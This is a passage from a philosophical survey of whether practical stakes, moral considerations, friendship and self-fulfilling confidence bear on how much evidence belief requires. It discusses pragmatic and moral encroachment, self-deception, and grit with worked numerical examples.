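| | $5 to believe the falsehood | $1,000,000 to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits count only when the evidence is balanced | Shouldn't believe | Shouldn't believe |
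| Benefits count only above a high threshold | Shouldn't believe | Should believe |
| One verdict, by expected value | Should believe | Should believe |
| Separate verdicts | No overall answer | No overall answer |

The first proposal resembles the modest reading of James. It avoids the problem of absurd bribes, but it doesn't cover Rinard's patient, whose evidence is against the belief she needs. Berker adds that benefits wouldn't be breaking a tie here, because balanced evidence already favours suspending judgement. Suppose the friends disagree about the books, and someone offers $1,000 for believing "odd" and $1,000 for suspending judgement. The benefits are equal, so the proposal permits either response. But surely the conflicting reports still make it better to suspend judgement, and an extra penny for believing "odd" wouldn't change that.

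Reisner proposed the high threshold in 2008. On this view, only evidence counts until the benefits at stake reach the threshold, after which only benefits count. Berker objects with a case in which a demon will hurt people if a woman believes that the number of books is odd, and her evidence is balanced. Only the threat counts, and it counts only against believing "odd", so she may believe "even" although her evidence doesn't favour it. Reisner also described a version that gives extra weight to the option the evidence favours when the benefits are compared. That solves the problem when the evidence is balanced. But if she gets strong evidence for "odd", the extra weight goes to the belief that would trigger the harm. Believing "even" and suspending judgement are then tied, so evidence that the number is odd has made it acceptable to believe that it is even.

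This happens because the method records which option the evidence favours but discards how badly the others did. Using expected value avoids this. With the scores used above, believing "even" is worth 0.7 when her credence in "odd" is 0.1, −0.5 when it is 0.5 and −1.7 when it is 0.9. She should believe "even" at first, then suspend judgement and keep it suspended.

The philosopher Richard Feldman avoids having to combine evidence and benefits by keeping the verdicts separate. He holds that there is one answer about what Dr. Fisch's evidence supports and another about what would benefit him, and no further fact about what he should believe all things considered. This view is coherent, but it gives Dr. Fisch little help in deciding whether to take the pill. Berker also argues that it leaves the contrast between evidence and benefits unexplained. The explanation can't be that reasons concerned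 with truth always favour neutrality when they balance, because a person looking for the truth may go to either of two equally good libraries.

Steglich-Petersen and Skipper defend a single verdict on what to believe by treating evidence as only part of a reason. They compare evidence to the odds of success in an ordinary plan. A 50-year-old clerk might love to be world heavyweight champion, but he has little reason to train for it because he would almost certainly fail. His reason depends on both how good the aim is and how likely he is to achieve it. Similarly, evidence shows how likely a belief is to be true, but it gives a person positive reason to believe only if she also has reason to want the truth on that subject. Reasons based on evidence and reasons based on money can then be weighed against each other, because both combine an aim with a chance of achieving it.

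This is the most workable of the four proposals, but it conflicts with Kelly's argument that evidence gives people reasons whatever their goals. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper can say that the train passenger would be at fault if he believed, without evidence, that the stranger's dog was called Rex. But on their account, what he overheard gives him no positive reason to believe it is called Biscuit, because he has no use for the dog's name.

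## The case that the stakes decide how much evidence is enough

Pragmatists let a bribe or a comforting feeling count in favour of a belief. Many philosophers think this goes too far, but they also think that evidence alone can't determine how much evidence is enough. They think it depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. On their view, the $3,000 catch that Dr. Fisch would lose through a mistake affects how sure he needs to be, but the $5 he could earn by believing a falsehood has no bearing on whether the belief is justified.

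### Accepting a hypothesis

The philosopher Richard Rudner applied this idea to science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). His argument runs:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough.
3. How probable is enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
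4. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison before we accept that it doesn't, but we settle for less certainty that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He thought that scientists who ignore the question of how sure to be still answer it, only haphazardly. On this argument, how much evidence is enough depends on the harm a mistake would do, not on a manufacturer's hope that the drug is safe.

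Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, instead concluded from the same facts that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it 99.9 per cent probable that the batch contains no live virus. That may be enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. No single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would suit both. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

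Rudner had foreseen this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.999 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.999. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admits that his view has serious difficulties. One is that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probabilities attached.

Rudner's point is hard to avoid in practice. Before publishing the figure of 0.999, someone has to decide that the samples were clean and the test was working, and it makes sense to check more carefully if the vaccine is for children. Jeffrey could assign probabilities to those assumptions too, but the checking has to stop somewhere. Still, deciding when to stop checking is an action, and nobody disputes that the stakes should influence actions.

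If Jeffrey's advice suits everyone, Anna can decide what to do about her medicine with a credence of 0.25, without a threshold for belief. But few people can keep track of a probability for everything they rely on. They treat most of what they believe as simply true, so we still need to ask when they are entitled to do that.

### The bank on a Friday afternoon

The best-known example comes from Keith DeRose (1992), and Jason Stanley built on it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). Hannah and her wife Sarah drive to their bank on a Friday to pay in their wages, and see long queues. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, so she suggests coming back the next day. In one version, it doesn't matter when they pay in the money. In the other, a mortgage payment is due on Sunday and they could lose their house. Many people think that Hannah knows the bank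 will be open on Saturday in the first version but doesn't know it in the second, although she has the same evidence in both.

Suppose her credence that the bank will be open is 0.98, and that queueing today would be as bad as losing $20. If finding the bank closed would cost the couple $50, the expected cost of coming back tomorrow is 0.02 × $50, or $1, so they should go home. If it would cost $50,000, the expected cost is $1,000, so they should join the queue.

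Almost anyone can agree with that. Defenders of encroachment add that when the house is at risk, Hannah no longer *knows* that the bank will be open. Stanley connects knowledge with action: people may act on what they know, and Hannah may not act on this. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath make a similar argument about justified belief:

1. If a person is justified in believing something, she is justified in acting on it.
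2. With her house at risk, Hannah isn't justified in acting on the claim that the bank will be open.
3. So she isn't justified in believing it.

Gao, in *Self-deception and pragmatic encroachment*, quotes a version of their principle on which the claim must be supported well enough to justify *any* action based on it. This version faces the problem Jeffrey raised with the vaccine. Suppose a neighbour who has a cheque to pay in, but no deadline, asks Hannah whether the bank opens on Saturdays. The principle implies that she isn't justified in believing the bank will be open tomorrow, even though her memory is good enough for the neighbour's purposes.

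The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Hannah could reasonably say, "It'll be open tomorrow, but let's not bet the house on it." Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) point out in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* that she can believe it without relying on it if belief and reliance are only loosely connected. They also cite experiments in which raising the stakes had little or no effect on people's judgements about whether someone knew something.

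In 2012 Mark Schroeder gave another argument for encroachment. He holds that reasons to suspend judgement can't be evidence, because evidence always supports either a claim or its denial. He therefore identifies them with the bad consequences of error. But when two friends count the books in an office and disagree, their disagreement seems a good reason to suspend judgement, and it isn't a practical one.

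### Beliefs that wrong people

Some philosophers think moral stakes can raise the standard of evidence too. Quanbeck and Worsnip describe Andrew, a guest at a wedding where the waiters dress like the guests. He knows that nearly all the couple's friends are white and that most service workers in the city are Black. When he sees a Black man in a dinner jacket, he concludes that the man is a waiter and asks him for a drink, but the man is the wedding's only Black guest.

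If nine of the ten Black men in the room were waiters, Andrew's credence that a given one of them was a waiter should have been 0.9. Many people think he still shouldn't have believed it, even though a credence of 0.9 would be enough for them to believe that a football team will win.

Hirvelä distinguishes a moderate version of moral encroachment from a radical one. For moderates such as Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger, Andrew needs more evidence because he risks harming someone by acting on a false belief. Rima Basu and Schroeder hold the radical view that the belief can wrong the man even if Andrew never acts on it. In one of their examples, a recovering alcoholic has been sober for eight months when a visiting speaker spills wine on his sleeve. At home his wife smells the wine and concludes he has been drinking. He may feel she owes him an apology. Basu and Schroeder argue that nobody should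 apologize for a justified belief, so if she does owe him an apology, her belief wasn't justified.

Quanbeck and Worsnip reply that the smell may have permitted her to believe it without requiring her to. She could then have suspended judgement, and can apologize for not doing so. James Fritz objects more generally that a moral wrong might simply be a practical reason against holding a belief. The radical view has to explain why it also makes the belief *epistemically* unjustified. Basu thinks a racist belief can wrong someone even when it is true. But if that is right, more evidence of its truth wouldn't make it acceptable, so the problem can't be that the evidence falls short of a threshold.

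The radical view also has a problem with credences. Suppose the wife suspends judgement but stays 90 per cent confident that her husband has been drinking. He would hardly feel better if she told him so. If her suspicion itself wrongs him, raising her threshold for outright belief doesn't remove the suspicion, and lowering her credence would mean ignoring the smell of wine. There are moral stakes on the other side too, since if he has relapsed and she misses it, he may not get help in time.

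### What friends owe each other

Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud have argued that a good friend is slower than a stranger to believe that a friend has done wrong. Encroachment can explain part of this. Suppose money disappears from an office, and the evidence makes it 85 per cent likely that Omar took it. A colleague who barely knows him believes he did. Lena, his closest friend, has the same credence but suspends judgement, because a false belief in his guilt could end their friendship.

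However, Stroud's view also covers how a friend treats the evidence itself. If Lena looks for innocent explanations until her credence is 0.5, she has changed her mind about how strong the evidence is, not just asked for more of it than her colleague. The value of the friendship can't show that she was right to change her mind. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* discusses acceptance as an alternative to believing for moral reasons. Lena could defend Omar and treat him as innocent without settling whether he is.

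Friendship can also favour believing something on *less* evidence. In an example that Quanbeck and Worsnip adapt from Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul, a close friend begins a doctorate in a field where about one student in four never finishes. The friend is an average student, so the chance of finishing is about 0.75. A stranger could reasonably suspend judgement about whether the student will finish, but doing so as a friend looks like a lack of faith.

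### Pace's defence of James

Michael Pace has used moral encroachment to defend William James. According to a summary, *Michael Pace's "The Epistemic Value of Moral Considerations"* (2023), his paper begins with the complaint that moral arguments for believing in God are wishful thinking. Pace thinks neither Clifford nor James gave a principled account of when evidence is sufficient, and he argues that this depends partly on moral considerations. They call for caution if a false belief would do serious harm, as in Andrew's case, and for courage if the good of being right is much greater than the harm of being wrong. The summary mentions James's examples of friendship, belonging to a group and thinking charitably of others.

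On this view, Clifford can be right that nobody should believe on insufficient evidence, and James can be right that human needs can affect what we should believe. But Pace is stricter than James. He thinks people should withhold belief in a claim unless the evidence makes it more likely than not. He also thinks the amount of evidence a person needs depends on what she morally *ought* to care about, not on what she wants, so a man who longs to be a genius can't claim that he needs less evidence to believe he is one.

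Pace's argument helps fewer people than James hoped to help. James wanted to defend faith when intellect can't settle the question, but Pace's argument doesn't support someone whose credence that God exists is 0.5. It might support someone whose credence is 0.7, if the moral good of being right about God is great enough. An evidentialist could object that this good isn't evidence that God exists, but would then need some other reason to require a credence above 0.7.

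### Whether the standard can fall

Most defenders of encroachment use the stakes to demand more evidence, whereas motivated credence usually involves accepting less. The bank argument doesn't support lowering the requirement. It shows that Hannah shouldn't believe what she can't safely act on, but a claim can be safe to act on without any evidence for it. For example, nothing in Hannah's life depends on whether the number of stars is even, so she could safely act as if it were, but she wouldn't be justified in believing it.

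Schroeder's model allows the standard to move in both directions. As Gao explains it, a person should suspend judgement instead of believing a claim when

cost of falsely believing it − cost of leaving the question open > evidence for it

and should believe the denial instead of the claim when

cost of falsely believing the claim − cost of falsely believing the denial > evidence for the claim − evidence against it

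Under the first condition, people need less evidence when leaving a question open is bad for them. This applies equally to welcome and unwelcome answers. A patient who can't bear uncertainty has a reason to accept weaker evidence that she is healthy, but also weaker evidence that she is ill.

The second condition can favour one answer over the other, even against the evidence. Schroeder imagines Hannah and Sarah on a game show, where the last question is whether their bank will be open tomorrow. A correct answer doubles their winnings, a wrong "yes" loses them everything, and a wrong "no" leaves them with what they have. Hannah has good evidence for "yes", but Schroeder thinks it could be rational for her to believe "no". He admits this is more controversial than saying she should suspend judgement.

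The arithmetic is less favourable to "no" than it looks. If their winnings are W and Hannah's credence in "yes" is c, the expected winnings are:

- answering "yes": 2W × c
- answering "no": W × c + 2W × (1 − c)

"Yes" is better whenever c is above 2/3. If a second fortune would be worth only a tenth as much to them as the first, "yes" is better only above 0.92, so at a credence of 0.8 they should answer "no". But Hannah can answer "no" without believing it. On the way home she would presumably still plan to go to the bank in the morning. Lynch finds this gap between belief and acceptance in error-cost theories generally.

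Quanbeck and Worsnip are inclined to think that nobody may believe a claim at a credence of 0.5 or below, whatever the stakes. In Dorst's lottery, it is natural to think that Steve will win even though the credence that he will is only 0.48, which suggests that the limit is lower when a question has hundreds of possible answers. But 0.5 is a sensible minimum for a yes-or-no question, because a claim with a credence below 0.5 is less probable than its denial. Anna's credence that she is pregnant is well below 0.5, so the harm her medicine could do doesn't justify her in believing that she is.

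### Whether comfort is a cost of error

Lynch's argument about the distress of Gordon's parents implies that comfort isn't part of the stakes of being wrong. But defenders of encroachment need a principle that excludes it. Alex Worsnip argued in 2021 that none of their principles excludes every kind of bribe, threat and Pascalian reward. Melanie Sarzano's *In Defence of Moderate Pragmatism* replies with Moss's distinction between the *risks* and the *costs* of believing. Losing a house is a risk of believing that the bank will be open, since it happens only if the belief is false. The misery of believing that one's child is a criminal is a cost, since it comes with the belief whether or not the belief is true. On Sarzano's view, risks can change how much evidence a person needs, but costs can't.

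This excludes the dying shipowner's comfort and any bribe paid just for holding the belief. It doesn't exclude a billionaire's $2,000 fine for false beliefs about the number of books in an office, because the fine is a risk like Hannah's. That seems harmless, since a fine for mistakes is a reason to be careful. Pascal's case is harder to accommodate, because if God punishes unbelievers forever, wrongly denying God's existence is the worst mistake anyone could make, and atheists would need to be almost certain they were right for their belief to be justified. Most defenders of encroachment don't want such threats to affect justification, though Matthew Benton does. Requiring a credence of at least 0.5 would prevent the threat of hell from justifying faith by itself, but the threat could still make atheism unjustified.

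Schroeder's model doesn't fit the distinction neatly either. Settling on an answer ends the strain of leaving a question open, whether or not the answer is true. If that relief can lower the standard of evidence, then the comfort of having some answer does count, though the comfort of a particular answer doesn't.

### Sensible caution and self-deception

In 2018 Sarzano pointed out that the error-cost theory of Friedrich, Trope and Liberman, which Mele uses to explain self-deception, seems to describe Hannah's caution too. Hannah needs stronger evidence that the bank will be open because a mistake would have serious consequences. Sarzano's self-deceiver, Fernando, is convinced that Steve loves him, despite plenty of signs that he doesn't. The truth would break Fernando's heart, so he demands overwhelming evidence before he will believe it. If the same mechanism is at work in both, it seems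 that either Fernando is rational or Hannah isn't.

Sarzano looks for a difference between Hannah and Fernando. Fernando's belief is false, but a self-deceived belief can be true by luck. He forms a belief while Hannah suspends judgement, but suspending judgement can also be irrational, as when a woman refuses to conclude that a friend loves her although everyone else can see it. He jumps to conclusions while she thinks carefully, but people form many rational beliefs quickly.

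Sarzano's preferred answer is that Hannah is worried about being wrong, while Fernando is avoiding a painful belief. Hannah still wants to find out whether the bank will be open, but Fernando doesn't want to find out about Steve. She can also say openly that her reason is the risk of losing the house, whereas he would insist that the evidence was on his side.

Gao objects that some self-deception does come from the fear of being wrong. Suzuki is a jealous husband. Several reliable friends have told him that his wife is faithful, and the only evidence against it is a few small changes in her behaviour. If he wrongly trusts her, he may lose her, and he fears that he would lose his mind as well. If he wrongly suspects her, he will only buy her more presents and spend more time with her. Gao suggests some numbers to illustrate this:

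| | That she is faithful | That she is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 8 | 1 |
| Cost of believing it falsely | 10 | 0.5 |

The difference in costs (9.5) is greater than the difference in evidence (7), so in Schroeder's model Suzuki should believe that his wife is unfaithful. Sarzano's answer doesn't explain what is wrong with this belief, because Suzuki can't be holding it for comfort when it makes him miserable.

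To solve this, Gao distinguishes two kinds of rationality. An ideal thinker would follow the evidence alone, so Suzuki's belief isn't ideally rational. But real people have limited time and attention, and it makes sense for them to be more careful where mistakes matter more. Gao thinks Suzuki's belief can be rational by that standard of *bounded* rationality.

This is a better defence of Hannah than of Suzuki. Limited time and attention can explain why people should check further when a lot is at stake, but not why someone with good evidence for one answer should believe the opposite. Suzuki could buy his wife presents while thinking that she was probably faithful. Gao suggests that readers who doubt the numbers can make misplaced trust even worse. But if a big enough fear can justify any suspicion, the model needs a limit, such as a minimum credence of 0.5, which would let Suzuki at most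 suspend judgement.

Another of Gao's examples mixes the two kinds of cost. Allison has good evidence that her husband is having an affair, and she is secretly having one herself. If she believes he is unfaithful, she will sue for divorce, and investigators will look into them both. If they find that only she has been unfaithful, he will get half her property. So she has good reason to be careful, but believing it would also wound her pride. Gao points out that both costs may help keep her from believing it, and then it is unclear whether she is being prudent or deceiving herself. It would help to know what she would think if her property were safe. If she still refused to believe it, her pride would be enough to explain her doubt.

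### Leaving credence alone

Hannah and Fernando also differ in how they treat their evidence. Hannah's credence should be 0.98 whether or not the house is at risk. If the risk made her think the bank would probably be closed, she would be anxious rather than careful. Fernando takes Steve's ordinary behaviour as proof of love, so his credence is too high whatever the threshold is.

A different threshold of evidence doesn't justify a distorted credence, such as the extra 9 points of trust that Thaler's participants gave to messages that suited their party. Comesaña argues in *Epistemic Pragmatism* that defenders of encroachment are mistaken to stop at the moderate view that preferences affect only how much evidence knowledge requires.

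Quanbeck and Worsnip think a person's preferences can matter without affecting epistemic justification. They imagine two Manchester City fans, Liam and Noel, who both have a credence of 0.9 that their team will beat Norwich City. Liam believes that City will win, while Noel, who is more afraid of being wrong, suspends judgement. Quanbeck and Worsnip say that neither is making a mistake, because in a certain range of credences the evidence permits belief but doesn't require it, and practical considerations can settle what a person should do. Hannah's belief that the bank will be open would be imprudent when the house is at risk, but no less justified by her evidence. Leary similarly treats high stakes as a practical reason against believing that doesn't change how much evidence is required.

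Within the range, any practical consideration can count, so Quanbeck and Worsnip don't need a principle to exclude comfort. Suppose the evidence permits belief when credence is above 0.8 and requires it above 0.97. If the dying shipowner's credence that his ship was sound is 0.85, he may believe it because it comforts him. If his credence that it was unsound is 0.85, he may suspend judgement. This is a mild version of Gilovich's double standard, with 0.8 as the threshold for "Can I believe this?" and 0.97 as the threshold for "Must I?" The shipowner as first described still may not believe that his ship was sound, because his evidence was poor.

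The wider the range, the more the view permits. Quanbeck and Worsnip would probably put its bottom above 0.5, but they don't say where the top is. They note that some philosophers think evidence never *requires* anyone to believe anything. If those philosophers are right, Fernando could refuse forever to believe that Steve didn't love him, as long as his credence was correct.

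## Beliefs that help to make themselves true

For most claims, the right credence doesn't depend on the credence a person already has. Hannah's bank is just as likely to open on Saturday whether she trusts her memory or doubts it. William James's climber is different, because confidence steadies his feet and so improves his chance of getting across. The Gifford lecture *Self-Verifying Beliefs* finds the same idea much earlier, in Virgil, who wrote of a crew in a boat race that "they can because they think they can".

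### Two credences that fit the facts

Suppose the climber has a 0.7 chance of making the leap if he is confident and a 0.3 chance if he isn't. Suppose also that he is confident whenever his credence in success is above 0.5.

| His credence | His actual chance | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | No, his credence is too high |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | No, his credence is too high |

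Only credences of 0.3 and 0.7 match the chance of survival that they produce. A climber at 0.3 who honestly considers his shaking legs will find no reason to change his mind, and neither will a climber at 0.7 who considers his steady legs. James saw that doubt can fit the facts too, and *Self-Verifying Beliefs (James)* (Lee, 2003) quotes him telling the climber, "doubt, and you shall again be right, for you shall perish". The evidence permits either credence, but the climber's need to survive favours 0.7, which more than doubles his chance.

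That need doesn't justify a credence of 0.95. Like the cancer patient's confidence beyond 0.4, the extra 0.25 has no support even once he holds the belief. It could also kill him, because if he noticed a ledge that would get him across nine times in ten, he would still jump at a credence of 0.95, when at 0.7 he should take the ledge.

The result also depends on how confidence affects his chance of success. If he needed near-certainty to steady his feet, as the cancer patient has to be *sure* of surviving, he would still tremble at a credence of 0.7, and 0.3 would be the only credence that matched his chance. If confidence instead helped gradually, so that his chance was 0.3 + 0.4c at a credence of c, a credence of 0.7 would give him a chance of only 0.58, and the only credence to match its own result would be 0.5. Need can influence which self-matching credence he holds only if there is more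 than one, which requires a fairly small change in confidence to make a large difference to the outcome.

Confidence can also do harm. Suppose a runner skips training if she is confident of finishing a marathon, which gives her a 0.4 chance of finishing instead of 0.6. If her credence is 0.6, she is confident and doesn't train, so her chance is only 0.4. If she lowers her credence to 0.4, she trains and her chance rises to 0.6. No credence will match her chance of finishing until she finds a way to train whatever she believes.

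### Exception or application

The confident climber satisfies evidentialism if it requires only that a belief fit the evidence a person has while holding it. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) remark that if self-fulfilling beliefs are justified, it is because they will be true if someone believes them, not because believing them would be good.

It is harder to see how he could reach that belief by reasoning. Before he makes up his mind, he knows only what his chance would be with confidence and without it. If he is a timid man and puts the probability that he will be confident at 0.1, his credence in success should be

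0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34

That is too low for him to be confident, so his chance falls to 0.3. The evidence would support 0.7 only if he knew he was confident, and he isn't yet.

Pruss (2018), in *Evidentialism, and self-defeating and self-guaranteeing beliefs*, gives a purer example of a belief that helps to make itself true. A mountaineer knows that he will clear a crevasse if he believes he will, but doesn't know whether he will come to believe it. Pruss offers this as a counterexample to the rule that people should form beliefs only on evidence.

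The philosopher David Velleman thinks people often properly believe something before they have evidence for it, because the belief will supply the evidence. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman takes an intention to be a self-fulfilling belief, namely the belief that one will do something because one has that very belief. Suppose a diner tells the waiter, "I'll have the salad." She hasn't studied her eating habits to find this out, and if she had said "the soup" instead, that would have come true too. Velleman's explanation is that people want to know what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect to do. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, his account is meant to explain why people feel free.

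Rik Peels defends a similar view. According to Cormik and Edelszten (2023), he claims that knowing a belief will make itself true can justify adopting it, not only keeping it. They also report that Gregory Antill disputes how much the prospect of self-fulfilment can justify.

The diner is guaranteed a true belief whether she chooses the salad or the soup, so the guarantee doesn't establish that she will eat the salad. The climber faces a similar problem. Whether he will make it depends on whether he is confident, but he would ordinarily decide how confident to be by asking whether he will make it. Someone who cares only about the truth could keep moving between these two questions without ever answering either.

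The diner's problem is easy to solve, because she can decide on the salad and then predict that she will eat it. The climber can decide only to jump, not to land on the other side. Even if Velleman is right about intentions, the climber's confidence that he will land has to come from something other than a decision, such as a hopeful temperament or a friend's encouragement.

The climber is therefore an exception to the rule that people should form beliefs only on evidence they already have, but he still follows the rule that people's beliefs should fit their evidence while they hold them. The first rule is presumably there to keep people from ending up with unsupported beliefs, and at 0.7 the climber's belief is supported. Evidentialists can allow this exception without giving up much.

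Evidentialists may find the *timid* climber more awkward. His credence of 0.3 fits his evidence perfectly, yet it seems a bad one to settle for. *Impermissible Self-Rationalizing Pessimism* uses this kind of pessimism, which provides evidence for itself, to argue for pragmatism. The argument relies on ordinary psychology, so critics can't dismiss it as a fantasy about demons or billionaires. An evidentialist can reply, as Kelly does about his pessimistic athlete, that the pessimism is rational even though it does harm. The climber may still have an excellent practical reason to get rid of his pessimism, and he could do so without becoming irrational.

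### Resolving against the odds

In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), Marušić asks what people should believe when they decide to do something they will probably fail at. One of his examples is a smoker who decides to quit, throws away her cigarettes and tells her friends that she won't smoke again. She has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they succeed, and she has no reason to think she is different. Someone who makes a wedding vow knowing the divorce rate has the same problem.

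Marušić argues that three plausible principles conflict here:

- If our evidence makes it likely that something won't happen, we shouldn't believe that it will.
- A decision is serious only if we believe we will do what we are deciding to do.
- A promise is sincere only if we believe we will do what we are promising to do.

He supports the principle about promises by pointing out that "I promise to come" and "I'll come, I promise" express the same promise. A speaker who uses the second wording asserts that she'll come, and nobody can sincerely assert what she doesn't believe.

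Marušić gives up the principle about evidence. He thinks we should believe we will do something if it is up to us and it is rational to decide to do it. This goes further than the argument about the climber, because Marušić assumes that failure remains likely even after a serious decision. Suppose one in five serious attempts to quit smoking succeeds, compared with one in twenty half-hearted attempts. Being serious quadruples a smoker's chance of quitting, but it supports a credence of only 0.2. If she believes outright that she will quit, her belief doesn't make quitting probable.

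His case therefore depends on the difference between predicting and deciding. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) observes that a person can predict that she will lose or decide to lose, and in a sense hold the same view of her future either way. Hieronymi thinks the important difference is in the reasons she uses. A chess player who predicts defeat may be thinking about her opponent's record, while a father who decides to lose is thinking about how much his daughter would enjoy winning.

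Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, consider someone who is thinking of running a marathon whose organizers hand out places by lottery. She can only estimate her chance of getting a place, but it is partly up to her whether she will train and keep running. If she merely estimates that too, she treats her own conduct as if it were outside her control, like the lottery. Evidence that marathons are hard still matters, because it helps her decide whether to enter and how to prepare.

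But people also need to predict their own conduct. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves, which seems to require considering how they are likely to go wrong. Suppose a landlord offers the smoker a flat on condition that she pays $5,000 if she ever smokes in it. If she has a 0.8 chance of starting again and would then smoke at home, her expected loss is $4,000. Marušić's view lets her treat the statistics as a sign of difficulty, and she might then go to a clinic, but it is less clear that the view would stop her from signing.

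She could avoid the problem by promising only to try. *Promising to Try* (2015) describes Marušić's reply that if trying requires her to resist temptation, she is still promising against the evidence, and if it doesn't, she has hardly committed herself. But she could promise something in between, such as seeing a doctor this week and telling her husband if she slips.

Marušić is right that a smoker who only waits to see what she will do hasn't decided anything, but that doesn't make it wrong for her to have a credence of 0.2 that she'll quit. He thinks that saying "I've decided to quit, but it is likely that I'll fail" shows a lack of seriousness. But she seems serious enough if she says it while throwing away her last packet and booking an appointment at the clinic.

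### Grit and stubbornness

Morton and Paul agree that commitment doesn't require belief in success. They describe a student who turns down a lucrative job and moves across the country to start a doctorate. She is fully committed even if she is unsure she will finish, and she only has to believe that she *can*. They think commitment should instead change how she responds to bad news.

People often abandon hard goals because they lose confidence, not because they give in to temptation. One disastrous essay may be enough for a student who hasn't chosen a subject to rule out English. Morton and Paul think that once she has committed herself to physics, she should need much stronger evidence than one bad exam to conclude that she isn't good enough. They hold that evidence about a distant goal often allows rational people to differ over when to draw that conclusion. Within that range, a person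 may follow a policy of asking for more evidence, which protects her from despairing too early, but the policy's usefulness is never one of her reasons for thinking that she will succeed.

Suppose the doctoral student starts with a credence of 0.4 that she will fail even if she keeps trying. Each setback is twice as likely if she is going to fail as if she isn't.

| Setbacks | Credence that she will fail |
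|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.91 |

An observer with a threshold of 0.7 will conclude after two setbacks that she is going to fail. If her own threshold is 0.9, she won't conclude this until the fourth. Morton and Paul want her to keep track of the setbacks in between and change how she works in response, until they add up to a reason for revising her confidence sharply. The same policy makes her slow to react to good news, which helps protect her from complacency.

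The table also shows a difficulty for their view. Suppose that finishing the doctorate is worth 100 to her, failing is worth 0, and switching to law has an expected value of 40. The doctorate's expected value is 43 after one setback and 27 after two. If she acts on her credence, she should leave after the second setback, whether or not she has concluded that she will fail. For grit to keep her there, either her decision must follow her outright belief instead, or her credence must lag behind the evidence as her outright belief does. Morton and Paul prefer to explain such decisions by outright belief, though they intend the outline of their account to cover credences too. An evidentialist will object to any credence that lags behind the evidence. Morton and Paul's best defence is that nobody knows exactly how strongly a bad exam predicts failure, so the evidence may not support one precise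 credence.

Morton and Paul place several limits on grit. Committing to a goal doesn't change the meaning of evidence a person already has. A woman who has often tried and failed to run a mile in under ten minutes can't resolve to become a world-class runner and then demand fresh proof that she won't. People also can't hold out against compelling evidence, or avoid it by never entering a race or showing anyone their writing. People admire those who beat terrible odds, but Morton and Paul point out that many others persevered on similar evidence and failed.

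The limit also depends on how much failure would harm a person. A student from a poor family who refuses to drop a class and then fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college. Morton and Paul cite a story from the psychologist Claude Steele about organic chemistry at Princeton, where a low grade can ruin a student's chances of entering medical school. When advisers told struggling students to drop the course and take it another way, most white and Asian students did so. Black students more often stayed on, and often got a low grade that hurt their chances. Morton and Paul think people with little to fall back on may do better to keep watching for signs of failure even after they commit. They find it distressing that the same perseverance could then be rational for a rich student and irrational for a poor one.

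In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) objects that commitment is the wrong thing to focus on. He compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine for the jackpot. Even if their odds are similar, perseverance seems reasonable only for the student, because her efforts affect the result. He concludes that people may resist discouragement only as far as the outcome is up to them.

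Morton and Paul can explain the gambler's case too, since he already has compelling evidence about how slot machines work. It is also unclear how much freedom adds to the student's chances. If the journal accepts one paper in twenty from people who work as hard as she does, that figure already includes the effect of hard work.

Marušić's other objections are stronger. Since commitment doesn't change how people should read evidence they already had, someone who researched a career carefully before committing to it has less room for grit than someone who rushed into it. And if a guidance counsellor asks the student why she expects to succeed where others failed, she can't answer that expecting it helps her carry on.

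Hope might keep her going without any such expectation. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Catherine Rioux argues that hoping to succeed through one's own efforts can be a source of grit. Morton and Paul think hope is easiest to justify in cases like serious illness, where a person has no good alternative, but the student could go to law school instead.

### Where belief makes no difference

The argument about the climber works only if his confidence changes his chances. Even Marušić's more permissive view applies only to what is up to us. In 3:AM's *evidence agency and bad faith*, he says that promising the impossible is quite different from promising something difficult, because the impossible isn't subject to our agency.

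Anna's pregnancy test falls outside these limits. After the faint line, the probability that she is pregnant is 0.25 whether her credence is 0.1, 0.25 or 0.9. Only a credence of 0.25 matches this probability, so she has no other matching credence to choose out of hope. She can resolve to look after herself if she is pregnant, but her resolve can't change whether she was pregnant when she took the test.

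Trust in another person sometimes works like the climber's confidence. Suppose Lena is thinking of lending money to her friend Omar, who has a 0.8 chance of repaying it if he senses that she believes in him and a 0.4 chance if he senses that she doesn't. If she believes in him whenever her credence that he will repay is above 0.5, then a credence of 0.8 or 0.4 would match the chance of repayment it produces, and she has good reason to prefer 0.8. This requires Omar to respond to what she believes and not only to how she acts. If kind treatment were enough, she could decide to treat him kindly whatever she believed, and then only a credence of 0.8 would match his chance of repaying.

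Her trust can't affect whether Omar took the money that disappeared from the office. If the evidence makes it 85 per cent likely that he did, it stays 85 per cent likely however much she believes in him.

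## Whether people gain from believing what they need

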